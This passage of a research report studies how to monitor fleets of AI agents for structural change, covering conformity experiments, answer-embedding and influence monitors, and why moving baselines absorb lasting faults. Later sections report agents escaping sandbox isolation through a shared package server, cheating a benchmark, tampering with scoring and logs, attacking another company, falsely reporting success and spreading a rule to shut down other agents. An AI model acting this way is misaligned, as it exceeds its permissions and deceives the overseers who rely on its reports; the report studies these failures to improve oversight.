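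This kind of variation is a serious problem for a control chart. If the example company estimated its limits from one collection and then monitored the other, the chart would signal a change that nobody had caused. A baseline period should therefore cover many separate sessions, even if a single busy day would provide enough runs. Loosely organised work will need wide limits to allow for this variation.

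Published comparisons of agent teams have the same problem. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) began as a test of two ways for agents to share what they had learned from failures. When neither showed a clear benefit, the researchers realised they should first have asked how much results vary between set-ups that give the agents equivalent inputs.

These measurements may not apply well to a fleet that runs for months, because each of Destefanis and Aste's teams started from nothing, wrote one small program and stopped. Agents that remember past work might settle into habits and vary less from day to day, or they might drift too slowly for a short run to show.

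### A guessing game that rewards different roles

Teams can also have structure without exchanging any messages. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of ten agents play a guessing game. Each agent guessed a number from 0 to 50, and the ten guesses had to add up to a hidden number. After each round, the agents learned only whether the sum was too high or too low. They couldn't see each other's guesses and didn't know the size of the group.

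The agents will usually fail unless some of them respond differently from others. If the hidden number is 253 and all ten agents make the same guess, their sum is a multiple of ten, so it can't equal 253. Agents that all respond the same way also tend to overshoot, because they all lower their guesses after "too high" and all raise them after "too low".

Riedl used GPT-4.1 to test three prompts on 200 groups each. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The persona prompt also gave each agent a character, such as a Serbian engineer who likes classical music. The third prompt added an instruction to think about what the other agents might guess and to complement them. Success rates did not differ significantly between the prompts.

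To compare how the groups were organised, Riedl used information decomposition. It starts from mutual information, I(X; Y), which measures in bits how much knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y. For two sources, X₁ and X₂, it divides the total into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

Redundant information is available from either source alone, unique information from only one of them, and synergistic information only from both together. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are the decisions of two review agents that each approve half of all changes, and Y is whether a change goes into service.

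| Rule for putting a change into service | Total bits | Redundant | Unique | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewers always agree, and their decision counts | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| They decide independently, and only one reviewer's decision counts | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| They decide independently, and exactly one must approve | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| They decide independently, and both must approve | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.50 |

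The rule that exactly one reviewer must approve would be strange in practice, but it has the same structure as the earlier example of three agents, in which no two agents' failures were correlated.

The last row depends on a choice of definition. Mutual information provides only three equations for the four unknown parts, so researchers have to define one part separately. In the table, redundant information is the smaller of the amounts that the two reviewers each provide alone. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, also describe a definition that gives 0.31 bits of synergy for the same rule instead of 0.50.

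In the guessing game, the sources were two agents' guesses in one round, and the target was the same agents' guesses in the next. Riedl also measured how well three agents' guesses together predicted the whole group's next error. Some apparent structure always arises by chance, so Riedl compared the results with shuffled data. Swapping guesses between agents removes lasting roles from the data, and shuffling the rounds removes the agents' reactions to earlier rounds.

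Riedl found signs of synergy with all three prompts, but the groups were organised differently. Lasting differences between agents were more common with personas than with the plain prompt, and most common with the instruction to think about others. Three agents' guesses predicted the group's next error better than shuffled data would only when the prompt included that instruction. The game is therefore a second example of groups that had similar success but different structures.

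The link between structure and success was weaker. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted which groups would succeed, but groups that had both did better (p = 0.014). This fits the idea that a team needs a shared aim as well as different roles. Riedl estimated that the third prompt, through its effect on synergy, raised the chance of success by about 3 percentage points, but the range of uncertainty around that estimate just reached zero.

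One reason for caution is that when Riedl sorted the guesses into three ranges instead of two, the result depended on how the analysis removed ordinary trends. With one method, groups given the plain and persona prompts showed synergy, but groups given the third prompt did not. With the other method, which compared the groups with simple simulated players, only groups given the third prompt showed it.

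The tests also reveal little about any single group. One test checked whether a group's error was more predictable than its members' guesses could explain. Only 3.5 percent of groups had a p-value below 0.05, compared with the 5 percent or so expected by chance. The combined result for all 600 groups was highly significant, but an operator has only one fleet to test.

The prompts did seem to affect success with other models. Personas raised the success rate from 60 to 75 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 51 to 71 percent for Qwen3. With 100 groups per prompt, chance would rarely produce differences this large. Better organisation may therefore show up in the score for some models and not for others.

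A year later, Riedl and Rosas reassessed the evidence. They distinguish five levels of evidence for synergy: detecting it, locating it, identifying its cause, controlling it and predicting it. They credit the guessing game with the first four, because Riedl assigned the prompts at random, and offer only a conjecture for the fifth. This assessment is not independent, since Riedl ran the original experiment. They also argue that a claim of synergy holds only for the chosen parts, target, time step and definition.

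Some of those limits would make the method hard to use on a fleet. A full decomposition becomes impractical with six or more sources, so researchers examine pairs or groups of three instead. The example company's 200 agents form 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million groups of three. Estimates of synergy also tend to be too high when data are scarce, as they would be for most of those pairs.

### Habits that single agents don't show

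In the guessing game, agents do best when they behave differently from one another. Other experiments reward agents for behaving alike, and show that a group can develop a preference that none of its members has alone.

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had copies of a language model, usually 24, play a naming game. In each step, two randomly chosen agents each pick a letter from a list. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters and isn't told in its prompt that it belongs to a larger group. In three of the four models tested, nearly all the agents were using the same letter by the 15th round.

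Agents without any memories showed no clear preference when choosing between the letters Q and M. Llama 3.1 chose M in 50.8 percent of 10,000 trials, which is within the range expected by chance. But by an agent's third encounter, the probability of choosing M had risen to about 56 percent, and groups settled on M more often than on Q.

The bias came from how the agents responded to past encounters. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next with probability 0.85, but an agent whose history had M and Q swapped chose Q with probability only 0.45. Many small differences like this, repeated over many encounters, pushed the whole group towards M. An operator who tested each agent separately, with an empty memory, would have found no bias.

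A small trial group might not reveal the bias either. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) simulated groups of many sizes from recorded probabilities of each model's choices. For one pair of words and one model, the share of groups that settled on the favoured word rose from 63 percent at the smallest of four sizes to 100 percent at the largest. In another case, Llama agents preferred one word when alone, but groups of six or more favoured the other.

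Critics doubt that these habits arise spontaneously. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, described the game to 14 models and asked whether it resembled any known theory. Most correctly identified it as a coordination game and the best move after a match as repeating the same choice. The models may therefore have been reproducing what their training data said about such games.

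In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered that the models believed they were playing against a single opponent. If every agent had kept its first successful letter, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the group would never have agreed. Knowledge of the game also doesn't explain why groups favour one arbitrary letter over another.

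The reply is convincing about the bias, but the criticism still matters for applying the results. Models that recognise a textbook game may converge more readily than they would in ordinary work, where they get no points for matching.

### Groups that tip and stay tipped

Most of these experiments compare separate groups. A few change one group while it is running, which is closer to what a monitor would have to detect.

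After a group had settled on one letter, Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other one. Above a certain share of the group, these committed agents converted all the others. That share depended heavily on the model and on which letter the group had been using. It was as low as 2 percent in one case, or one agent in a group of 48, and 67 percent in another. Some groups of Llama 3.1 agents switched to the letter they favoured without any committed agents.

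The score in this game is the share of encounters in which the letters match. It is close to 100 percent whether everyone uses Q or everyone uses M. An operator would see a temporary drop during the switch, if the chart was detailed enough, and then the same figure as before.

The switch itself isn't a structural change, because the agents still meet at random and still agree with each other. In a working fleet, however, a new habit could change the structure. Suppose the example company's coding agents usually send even small corrections to review, but a few start labelling theirs "trivial" and skipping review. If the others copy them, the fleet will lose part of its checking step.

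De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied what happens after the source of such a change has gone. They repeatedly showed one agent the opinions of all the others and asked which of two opinions, A or B, it supported. The probability that an agent chose A closely followed the formula

P = ½ × (1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

where m is the share of agents supporting A minus the share supporting B, β is the strength of conformity, and h is the model's own preference for A. (The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1.)

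Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. In an evenly divided group, an agent chooses A 60 percent of the time. If 48 of 50 agents already support B, an agent chooses A only about 4 percent of the time, so the group stays near that split. The same 50 agents can therefore settle with nearly all supporting A or nearly all supporting B, depending on where they started.

De Marzo and colleagues tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions. According to their fitted formula, groups of Gemini agents could get stuck on the opinion they would not normally choose for about 60 percent of the pairs, and groups of ChatGPT agents for about 30 percent. In one experiment, the researchers added 35 agents that always supported one side to a group of 50, and the group kept its new opinion after they removed those agents. On a different topic, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

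These numbers are large compared with the size of the group, and the agents could see everyone's opinion, whereas most agents in a fleet see the work of only a few others. The experiment still points to a practical difficulty, because after the 35 agents left, the group had the same members, model and prompts as at the start. An engineer who inspected it only then would find no cause for the change, and would need records from when the extra agents were present.

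## Tests of monitors built for groups of AI agents

In the experiments above, the researchers knew how each team differed from the others and could read the transcripts afterwards. A monitor has to detect a change without that knowledge. Several research groups have recently tested monitors designed for groups of AI agents. One of the most developed approaches compares the agents' answers to a fixed set of questions and doesn't use the messages between them.

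### A map built from answers

Bridgeford and Helm (2026), in *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems*, assume that an operator can question the agents but can't see how they work inside or whom they talk to. Their method has four steps:

1. Ask every agent the same questions at each time point, several times each, because a model's answers vary.
2. Turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Average the repeated answers to each question.
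3. Measure the distance between every two sets of averages, including those from different agents and different times.
4. Place each agent at each time as a point on a map with few dimensions.

The last step chooses the positions z so that distances on the map match the measured distances D as closely as possible. It minimises

Σ (|zᵢ − zⱼ| − Dᵢⱼ)²

over all pairs of points. Because all the times share one map, an agent that keeps giving the same answers stays in about the same place, and an agent whose answers change moves.

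An agent's position on the map always moves somewhat by chance. To test whether an agent really changed between two dates, Bridgeford and Helm pool its answers from both dates, split them at random into two groups, and measure how far apart the groups would be on the map. They repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits that put the groups at least as far apart as the answers from the two actual dates.

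A second test checks for change in a whole group. It compares the set of agents' positions on one date with the set on the other. To estimate how much difference to expect by chance, it swaps the two dates at random for each agent. This needs much less computing, but it loses information about individuals. If a review agent that specialises in security traded specialisms with one that specialises in page design, the two sets would be the same, so the group test would miss the change, although the test for single agents could detect it.

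### Ninety-nine simulated members of Congress

Bridgeford and Helm tested the method on a natural experiment, an outside event that should change some answers but not others. They created 99 agents, each imitating a member of the United States Congress. All used the same small language model, Ministral 8B. Before answering a question, each agent looked up the two most relevant posts its member had written on Twitter up to a given date.

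The researchers questioned the agents as of 14 dates, at the end of March and September in each year from 2018 to 2024. For each date, every agent answered 100 questions about public health, 100 about general politics and 100 about sweets, and answered each question 25 times. The underlying model never changed, so lasting differences in the answers had to come from the posts.

If the method works, the Covid pandemic should have moved the agents most on public health. Bridgeford and Helm ranked the 13 intervals between the 14 dates by how far the agents moved on average, and compared that ranking with how close each interval was to April 2021, the middle of the pandemic's first two years. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

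| Questions | Kendall's tau | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Public health | 0.51 | 0.014 |
| General politics | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Sweets | 0.01 | 0.956 |

The largest movements on public health clustered around the pandemic, but those on sweets did not. A general drift in how members wrote their posts would probably have affected both topics. The contrast with general politics is less convincing. With only 13 intervals, tau has a standard deviation of about 0.21 by chance, so the difference between 0.51 and 0.34 is weak evidence.

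The experiment is good evidence that the map can show a change in what agents know, but much weaker evidence that it can show a change in structure, because the simulated members never exchanged messages. The real members responded to each other and worked on the same laws, and Bridgeford and Helm point out that the members' posts depend on this hidden network. But the researchers had no record of how the network changed, so they couldn't check whether the map reflected those changes.

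### False positives and the choice of questions

The test for single agents gives too many false positives. In simulations where an agent had not changed, the test reported a change between 5 and 10 percent of the time, when the rate should have been 5 percent. For the example company's 200 agents, that would mean 10 to 20 false positives in every comparison of two dates. The extra false positives occur because shuffling one agent's answers also changes its distances to all the other agents, which disturbs the map.

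Collecting more answers to each question reduces the excess false positives. Bridgeford and Helm also describe a version that builds the map from some of the answers and tests for movement with the rest. Its false-positive rate is close to 5 percent, but it misses slightly more real changes. They accepted the higher false-positive rate for the main Congress results because this version would have required four times as much computing. The excess should affect all three topics about equally, so it can't easily explain why only the public-health answers followed the pandemic. It matters more to an operator who wants to know which agent has changed. The group test's false-positive rate stayed at about 5 percent in most simulations.

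An operator who had asked the same agents only about sweets would have found no sign of the pandemic. Bridgeford and Helm write that nobody yet has a principled way to decide how broad a set of questions must be.

Asking enough questions also takes a lot of computing time. Each topic required 247,500 answers per date, which took about three hours on one high-end processor. For 200 agents, the procedure would need half a million answers per check, from a fleet that normally handles 1,000 requests a day. The method also treats the answers as independent. An agent with memory might answer a question differently the 25th time because it remembers the first 24, so an operator would have to use temporary copies of the agents or turn their memory off.

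### A control chart for agents that learn

Comparing a system at two dates flags any change, including changes the operator wants. For example, agents that remember past work should give different answers as they learn. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) therefore introduces a chart that can allow for normal change.

They start from the same map and add a second one, on which each point is a time instead of an agent. Two times are close together if the whole group was in a similar state at both. In their experiments this second map is a line, so each time has a single number, which they plot on a Shewhart chart. The number summarizes the whole group, so an alarm doesn't show which agent changed.

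Helm and colleagues tested the chart on five simulated workers, each an agent using GPT-4o mini. The agents had to answer 50 questions, 40 with fixed answers and 10 with answers that changed from time to time, like a question about today's weather. Each agent started with the answers to 10 questions, with no overlap between agents. At every step, each agent picked another at random, asked it five questions and could store the replies. When a correct answer changed, only the agent that had started with that question received the update, so the others had to learn it by asking.

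The first comparison was between two kinds of memory. Agents that kept the first answer they learned soon got only about 20 percent of the changing questions right. Agents that favoured recent memories did much better. On the map, the agents with outdated answers settled in one place, while the better-informed agents kept moving. A chart of the first group would look stable, so stability on this kind of chart is poor evidence that agents are doing well.

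Helm and colleagues then charted the agents that kept learning. With a fixed baseline, estimated from steps 100 to 300, the plotted number drifted below the lower limit and the chart raised repeated alarms, although nothing was wrong. With a moving baseline of the latest 200 steps, the limits followed the drift and the number stayed mostly within them. This comparison comes from one example run, and Helm and colleagues don't report how many alarms each chart gave. But other learning agents would probably show the same difference, because the reason for it is simple.

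The chart also could not have worked as a live monitor, because Helm and colleagues calculated the map from all the steps together and each position depended partly on later data. To monitor agents live, an operator would have to fix the map's coordinates using an initial reference period. If some agents were already behaving badly during that period, their behaviour would help define the map the operator later uses to judge them.

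### How a changed fleet becomes green again

A moving baseline prevents alarms about learning because it treats any change that has lasted long enough as normal. Helm and colleagues prove that it must also treat a lasting fault as normal.

Let S be today's value on the chart, and let m and s be the mean and standard deviation of the previous w values. The chart signals when S is more than k standard deviations from m, so the decision depends only on

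Z = (S − m)/s

Now suppose that something raises every value by δ from a certain day on. After w days, all the values in the baseline include the extra δ, and so does today's. The baseline's mean is then m + δ, while its standard deviation is still s, because adding the same amount to every value doesn't change their spread. The new result is

Z = ((S + δ) − (m + δ))/s = (S − m)/s

The shift cancels out, so from then on the chart signals only at its false-alarm rate, however large δ is.

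The proof assumes that the values are independent and that the shift changes only their mean. Helm and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated values were not independent, and warn that the alarm rate might not return to its old level if the variance changes. But a change that only stretches the distribution would also cancel out, since it multiplies the top and bottom of the formula by the same number. A lasting difference in the alarm rate requires a change in the distribution's shape, such as more frequent extreme values.

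The warning usually fades long before w days have passed. While the baseline contains both old and new values, the gap between them increases its standard deviation, which widens the limits. Suppose the example company's share of reviewed code changes falls by three standard deviations, from 98 to 96.8 percent, and stays there. The table compares the original fixed limits with a moving baseline of 60 days, ignoring errors in the estimated limits.

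| Days since the first changed day | Chance of a signal that day, fixed baseline | Chance of a signal that day, moving baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 50% | 13% |
| 10 | 50% | 2% |
| 30 | 50% | Less than 0.01% |
| 60 or more | 50% | 0.3% |

After a month, the chart with the moving baseline is less likely to signal than if nothing had changed. It has about a one in twelve chance of never signaling the fall.

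Larger changes don't keep the alarm going for much longer. If a fraction f of the baseline comes from after the change, today's value is (1 − f)δ away from the baseline's mean. For a very large shift, the baseline's standard deviation is about δ√(f(1 − f)). Dividing one by the other gives

Z ≈ √((1 − f)/f)

which drops below 3 once f is more than a tenth. With limits at three standard deviations, a 60-day baseline therefore signals even an enormous change for only about six days, and a 200-step baseline for about 20 steps. Helm and colleagues' own approximation leaves out the widening of the limits, so it suggests a longer warning than an operator would get.

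Shorter baselines also raise the rate of false alarms. By Helm and colleagues' formula, a baseline of 60 normally distributed values gives a false alarm on about one day in 240, compared with the ideal of one in 370. Switching to a CUSUM, which adds up small deviations, doesn't solve the main problem if its reference values come from a moving baseline, because that baseline eventually adjusts to a lasting shift.

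Helm and colleagues also show that a monitor with a moving baseline can miss a change that is gradual enough, because the baseline moves with it. They conjecture that no monitor can ignore all legitimate learning and still detect every harmful drift.

With a fixed baseline, the alarms continue until somebody fixes the fault or decides to accept the new state. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026), which treats the monitoring of language models as change-point detection, suggests suspending old calibrations after a detector signals and rebuilding them for the new conditions. If someone reviews the change before accepting it, this is safer than a moving baseline, which rebuilds the limits whether or not anyone has reviewed the change.

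### Answers instead of links

The main gap in this work is that the monitors track agents' answers but not the links between agents. In Helm and colleagues' main simulations, each of the five agents chose its partners from all the others with equal probability. The network had no groups that could merge and no checking step that an agent could bypass. Their larger simulations had up to 100,000 agents and included sparser networks, but used a simple rule for passing on answers instead of the language model. Helm and colleagues didn't test a change in the network.

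Links between agents can still affect their answers. *Consistent estimation of generative model representations in the data kernel perspective space* (2024) mentions an earlier experiment with the same kind of map, in which the communication structure among language models influenced how the models and the whole system developed. A monitor that tracks answers might therefore detect a new pattern of links, but only after different information has passed between the agents.

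In the example of the two triangles and the ring, all six agents would give the same answers before and after the rewiring. The map would change only after a wrong price had spread, and only if one of the questions depended on that price. If the coding agents began to skip review, they might still give the same answers to every technical question. Asking them who must approve a change would reveal the skipped review only if their answers matched what they did.

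However, the agents' answers could be more useful than the links between them for detecting one type of structural change. If the review agents become more alike, their points on the map should move closer together, even if they exchange no more messages than before. That would give the operator a reason to check whether they miss the same faults, though it wouldn't prove that they do.

### Rules for a task in progress

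Other researchers' monitors do use the links, but mostly to look for trouble within a single task rather than a lasting change in how a fleet works. *DIG to Heal* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) records a team's work as a Dynamic Interaction Graph with two kinds of node. An activation is one period of work by one agent, and an event is a message, task or result. Arrows run from each activation to the events it produced, and from each event to the activations it triggered. The graph also records whether the agent used, postponed, forwarded or dropped the event.

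Each time an agent produces a new event, the software holds it back briefly and checks the graph for seven patterns:

- An agent submits a final answer while work is still open.
- All the work is done, but no agent submits an answer.
- An event has no recipient.
- Work remains, but all the agents are waiting.
- Agents keep forwarding an event without using it.
- One agent receives results that come from unrelated parts of the task.
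- Two agents solve the same part.

If the software finds one of these, it adds a note to the event, sends it to a different agent or creates a new event to restart the work.

Yang and colleagues tested this on teams of four or six language-model agents that had no assigned roles. They ran ten trials with the system and ten without it in each of ten settings. The error score added the share of the work that was missing to the share that agents had done more than once. These are four of the results for a counting task:

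| Team and workload | Error without the system | Error with it | p-value (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six equal agents, at full capacity | 0.100 | 0.017 | 0.271 |
| Six equal agents, twice their capacity | 0.850 | 0.775 | 0.004 |
| Four equal agents, twice their capacity | 0.688 | 0.588 | 0.037 |
| Four unequal agents, twice their capacity | 0.735 | 0.533 | 0.038 |

The first row has the largest percentage reduction, 83 percent, but with ten runs each it could easily be due to chance. The average error was lower with the system in nine of the ten settings, but the difference was statistically significant only in the three shown in the other rows, and the teams still made large errors in those. The number of detected failures rose significantly in seven settings, partly because the system kept teams working that would otherwise have stopped early. In a single trial with 20 agents, the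 team finished within 70 seconds with the system and had no result after 120 seconds without it.

These are real runs of language models, and the rules use the order and direction of the links, which a message total omits. But the rules are fixed and the system has no baseline period, so it can detect that one task is stuck but not that tasks now take a different route from last month's.

Several structural changes would also pass all seven checks. For example, a coding agent could skip review and send a change straight to a release agent, which puts it into service. This would break none of the rules, because the event has a recipient, the recipient uses it, and no work remains open. However, two review agents that independently read the same change could trigger the rule against solving the same part twice, although the company may want that duplication. An operator would need to add rules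 that describe the fleet's intended structure.

### Measuring influence between agents

A link can also lose its effect while the number of messages stays the same. If the coding agents stop acting on the reviewers' comments, block rates will not show it. Some researchers therefore try to measure how strongly one agent's messages influence what another does next.

Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026), in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, define a measure for conversations between two sides. Suppose a coding agent submits a change (A), a reviewer comments on it (B), and the coding agent then sends its next message (C). The contribution of the reviewer's comment is

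I(B; C | A)/H(C | A)

The denominator is the uncertainty about C, in bits, once A is known. The numerator is the part of this uncertainty that B removes. If the coding agent revises half of its changes, and A doesn't help predict which ones, the uncertainty is 1 bit. The contribution is then 1 if the comment always determines whether the agent revises, and 0 if the agent ignores it.

Their other measure, closure, checks whether each stage receives the message that the previous stage sent, apart from any planned shortening or filtering. It could reveal a handoff that loses part of its content while each agent reports success.

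Hafez and colleagues calculated both measures for 2,171 conversations between people, 58 between a person and a language model, and eight between language models. In one check, they replaced each reply with another from the same conversation and left the surrounding messages unchanged. The measured contribution fell by 87 to 92 percent, depending on how they chose the replacements. The measure therefore depends on the specific reply, not only on its length or general subject.

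This check is still far from detecting drift. It used only the three longest conversations with a model and the pooled conversations between models. All 58 conversations with a model came from one of the researchers. Closure held automatically because one log entry served as both the sent and the received message. Hafez and colleagues say they have not validated a detector, and they did not test a known change, an alarm threshold or a false-alarm rate.

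The contribution measure also needs long records. In their simulations of a moderate effect, it gave a clear result 14 to 24 percent of the time with 23 to 39 exchanges, and 84 percent of the time with 250. Many pairs of agents in the example fleet would take months to exchange that many messages, so the company might have to combine the records of whole groups, which would bring back some of the problems of averaging.

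*CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) tested a related idea more thoroughly. Its monitor estimates how strongly each agent influences every other agent through messages, shared memory, tools and the way tasks run. It measures influence by how much one agent's recent activity improves a prediction of another's next action, compared with a prediction from the second agent's history alone. The monitor then looks for influence that grows, spreads and reinforces itself across the network, which could mean that a harmful instruction or a mistake is passing from agent to agent.

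The test used 2,908 records of agent teams, which were built with four software frameworks and mostly ran GPT-5.4. The monitor detected planted cascades clearly more often than filters that inspected one message at a time. Detection rates for other link-based methods mostly fell between the two. These results are the best evidence so far that links between real language-model agents carry information that separate messages don't.

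However, the test covered attacks that unfold within a few turns, not a reorganisation that lasts for weeks. Most of the scenarios contained an attack, while nearly all of a normal fleet's tasks are harmless. Venkatesh and colleagues compared the methods at a threshold where 5 percent of harmless runs raise an alarm, which would mean about 50 false alarms a day at the example company's 1,000 daily requests.

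### Drift figures from simulated agents

The Agent Stability Index, proposed in *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026), comes closest to the monitor an operator would want for slow changes in structure. It compares a group's recent behaviour with the group's first 20 interactions. Three of its 12 parts measure coordination: how often agents agree, how many messages a handoff takes, and how closely each agent sticks to certain types of task. The maximum score of 1 means perfect stability, and the index signals drift when it stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions.

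The paper's figures come from 847 simulated workflows with artificial labels for correct and incorrect work, not from observing real agents, and Rath repeatedly calls the results "projected". In these simulations, detectable drift appears after a median of 73 interactions, and the success rate is 87.3 percent in stable groups but 50.6 percent in groups that have drifted. The limitations section is confusing because it refers to data from financial services and observation periods of up to 18 months, but according to the methods section, those months were simulated too.

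The figures therefore follow from what Rath assumed about drifting agents, and can't show how often or how fast real agents drift. Part of the result is also circular because the index includes the rate of human intervention, so groups with a low index will tend to need more interventions by definition.

Tracking roles and handoffs, as Rath proposes, is still useful, but combining the measures into one index creates another aggregate metric. Each coordination measure has a weight of about 8 percent. Suppose all 12 measures start at 0.94, the starting value of the index in one of Rath's simulations, and the role measure then falls to zero. The index would drop only to 0.86, so the fleet would lose its whole division of labour without setting off the alarm.

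Even a separate chart of the role measure would miss some changes. The measure uses the mutual information between agents and task types, which shows how well an agent's identity predicts its work. If the testing and review agents completely exchanged jobs, identity would predict work as well as before, so the measure would end up unchanged.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) also relies on simulated behaviour. Its monitor compares each agent's movement with a limit for normal variation, and it correctly classified all 17 agents. The ten unchanged agents reached between 0.6 and 0.9 times the limit, and the seven with added drift reached between 3.3 and 8.3 times. Almost any reasonable threshold would have separated groups this far apart, so the result is little evidence of how the monitor would handle smaller changes in real agents.

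## Observations of deployed agents and cloud services

Very little public evidence exists about structural change in working agent fleets. Incident reports from 2025 and 2026 seem to contain no clear case of a commercial fleet that reorganised itself while its success rate, latency and cost stayed normal. Such changes may be rare, or operators may not notice or report them. The best-documented incident comes from a research environment, and most of the other evidence comes from a small live experiment and a social network for agents.

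Vendors and researchers sometimes present the problem as well documented without providing a documented case. In VentureBeat's *AI teams agreed on the wrong answer in 75% of debates* (2026), an executive at Outshift, part of Cisco, explains that a low token bill can mean that agents skipped the work needed to reach a correct agreement. This is plausible, but Outshift sponsored the article, and the example is not a documented deployment. Hafez and colleagues state that systems built on language models lose information while every component reports success, but the conversations they analysed contain no such fault. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (August 2026), Hochstein still expected the most striking failures to lie ahead.

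### Agents that were meant to be isolated

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company didn't intend to release. Each agent ran in its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, so the interaction network should have had no links between agents.

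The agents created links to one another by turning Artifactory, a server that stores software packages, into a message board. Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside researchers who investigated at OpenAI's offices, reports that about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July, and that 700 of them joined the attack. The board's users exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the programmer Simon Willison, or about eight per agent per day.

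At first, the agents used the board to help each other cheat. Within four hours they had a method that worked throughout ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. This structural change could have raised the success rate on a dashboard.

The public accounts don't show whether OpenAI's ordinary metrics looked normal, but there were warning signs. The behaviour first appeared in May, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. On 4 July, the agents' traffic destabilised the Artifactory server, which OpenAI rebuilt before resuming its tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company as admitting that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

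Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Willison writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face announced on 16 July that autonomous agents had attacked it, and OpenAI got in touch to ask whether it was affected. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen passwords and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

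In principle, this change was easy to detect. Isolated agents normally exchange no messages, so a monitor needs no baseline period and can raise an alert at the first one. But a monitor that recorded only direct calls between agents would probably have missed the board, because each message passed through a server that the agents could use for other purposes. Destefanis and Aste included files in their networks for the same reason.

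METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on only six days of work at OpenAI. It is good evidence that agents can build a large unplanned network, but not that fleets doing ordinary office work are likely to.

### Six agents in a live experiment

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents their own computers, e-mail accounts, lasting memory and access to the chat service Discord. Over two weeks, 20 researchers used the agents and tried to make them misbehave. The paper describes 11 cases of harmful or risky behaviour and five in which the researchers' attempts mostly failed.

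Agents can develop a new pattern of interaction while using few tokens. In one case, a researcher told two agents to reply to each other's messages. They continued for at least nine days and designed a coordination protocol, and one of them set up a recurring job to check for new messages indefinitely. They used about 60,000 tokens, or fewer than 7,000 a day. The 16-agent teams in Destefanis and Aste's experiment used more than five times as many in a single run. A conversation like this would be very unlikely to trigger an alert on total cost.

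The agents also reported successes that hadn't happened. One said it had deleted a secret when the data was still easy to recover. When a researcher asked the same agent to keep checking a file, it started two background programs that would never stop and reported "Setup Complete!" A success rate based on such reports would count both tasks as successes.

In another case, two agents made the same mistake while appearing to check each other. A researcher e-mailed both, pretending to be their owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both agents correctly suspected a trick, but they confirmed their suspicion by asking the Discord account whether it was genuine, and an impostor would also have said yes. One agent praised the other's agreement as "good redundancy", though both had relied on the same flawed check. This is a small live example of the correlated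 reviewers described earlier.

Agents can also become more alike for good reasons. When a researcher asked the same two agents to move a file, one refused and the other complied. Later their owner reminded them to check their e-mail, and they posted summaries of their work in a shared channel. The agent that had refused warned the other about the researcher, and the other adopted the stricter policy. This probably made them safer, but it also made them less independent, since they would now judge such a request the same way.

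Harmful rules can spread by the same route. One researcher persuaded an agent to follow a "constitution" stored in an online document that the researcher could edit. After some edits, the agent tried to shut down other agents, and it shared the document with another agent without being told to.

Shapira and colleagues did not measure how often these events happen. People started most of the agents' actions, including the nine-day conversation, and scheduled tasks often failed to run. The study had no baseline period or dashboard, so the cases show what live agents can do but not what their operators' metrics would have shown.

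### Fast replies and shallow conversations on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site similar to Reddit that opened on 28 January 2026 for AI agents only, provides far more data. Most agents there run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that wakes them at regular intervals. At each "heartbeat", an agent can download a checklist from Moltbook and follow it, for example by reading new posts and commenting on them. Moltbook's public records show how large numbers of agents interact outside a controlled experiment, although these agents aren't a fleet in this report's sense because they have many owners and no common task.

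Eziz (2026), in *Fast Response or Silence*, studied 223,317 comments from the first week. Only 9.6 percent received a reply, but half of those replies arrived within 4.55 seconds. The analysis treats these as two separate parts of one result:

Chance of a reply within five minutes = chance of any reply × chance that a reply takes less than five minutes

With Eziz's numbers, that is 9.6 percent × 98 percent, or 9.4 percent. Even instant replies would raise the result only to 9.6 percent. A dashboard of median reply time would make conversation appear to be flourishing, because the median leaves out comments that received no reply. By the same method, 36 percent of comments on Reddit received replies.

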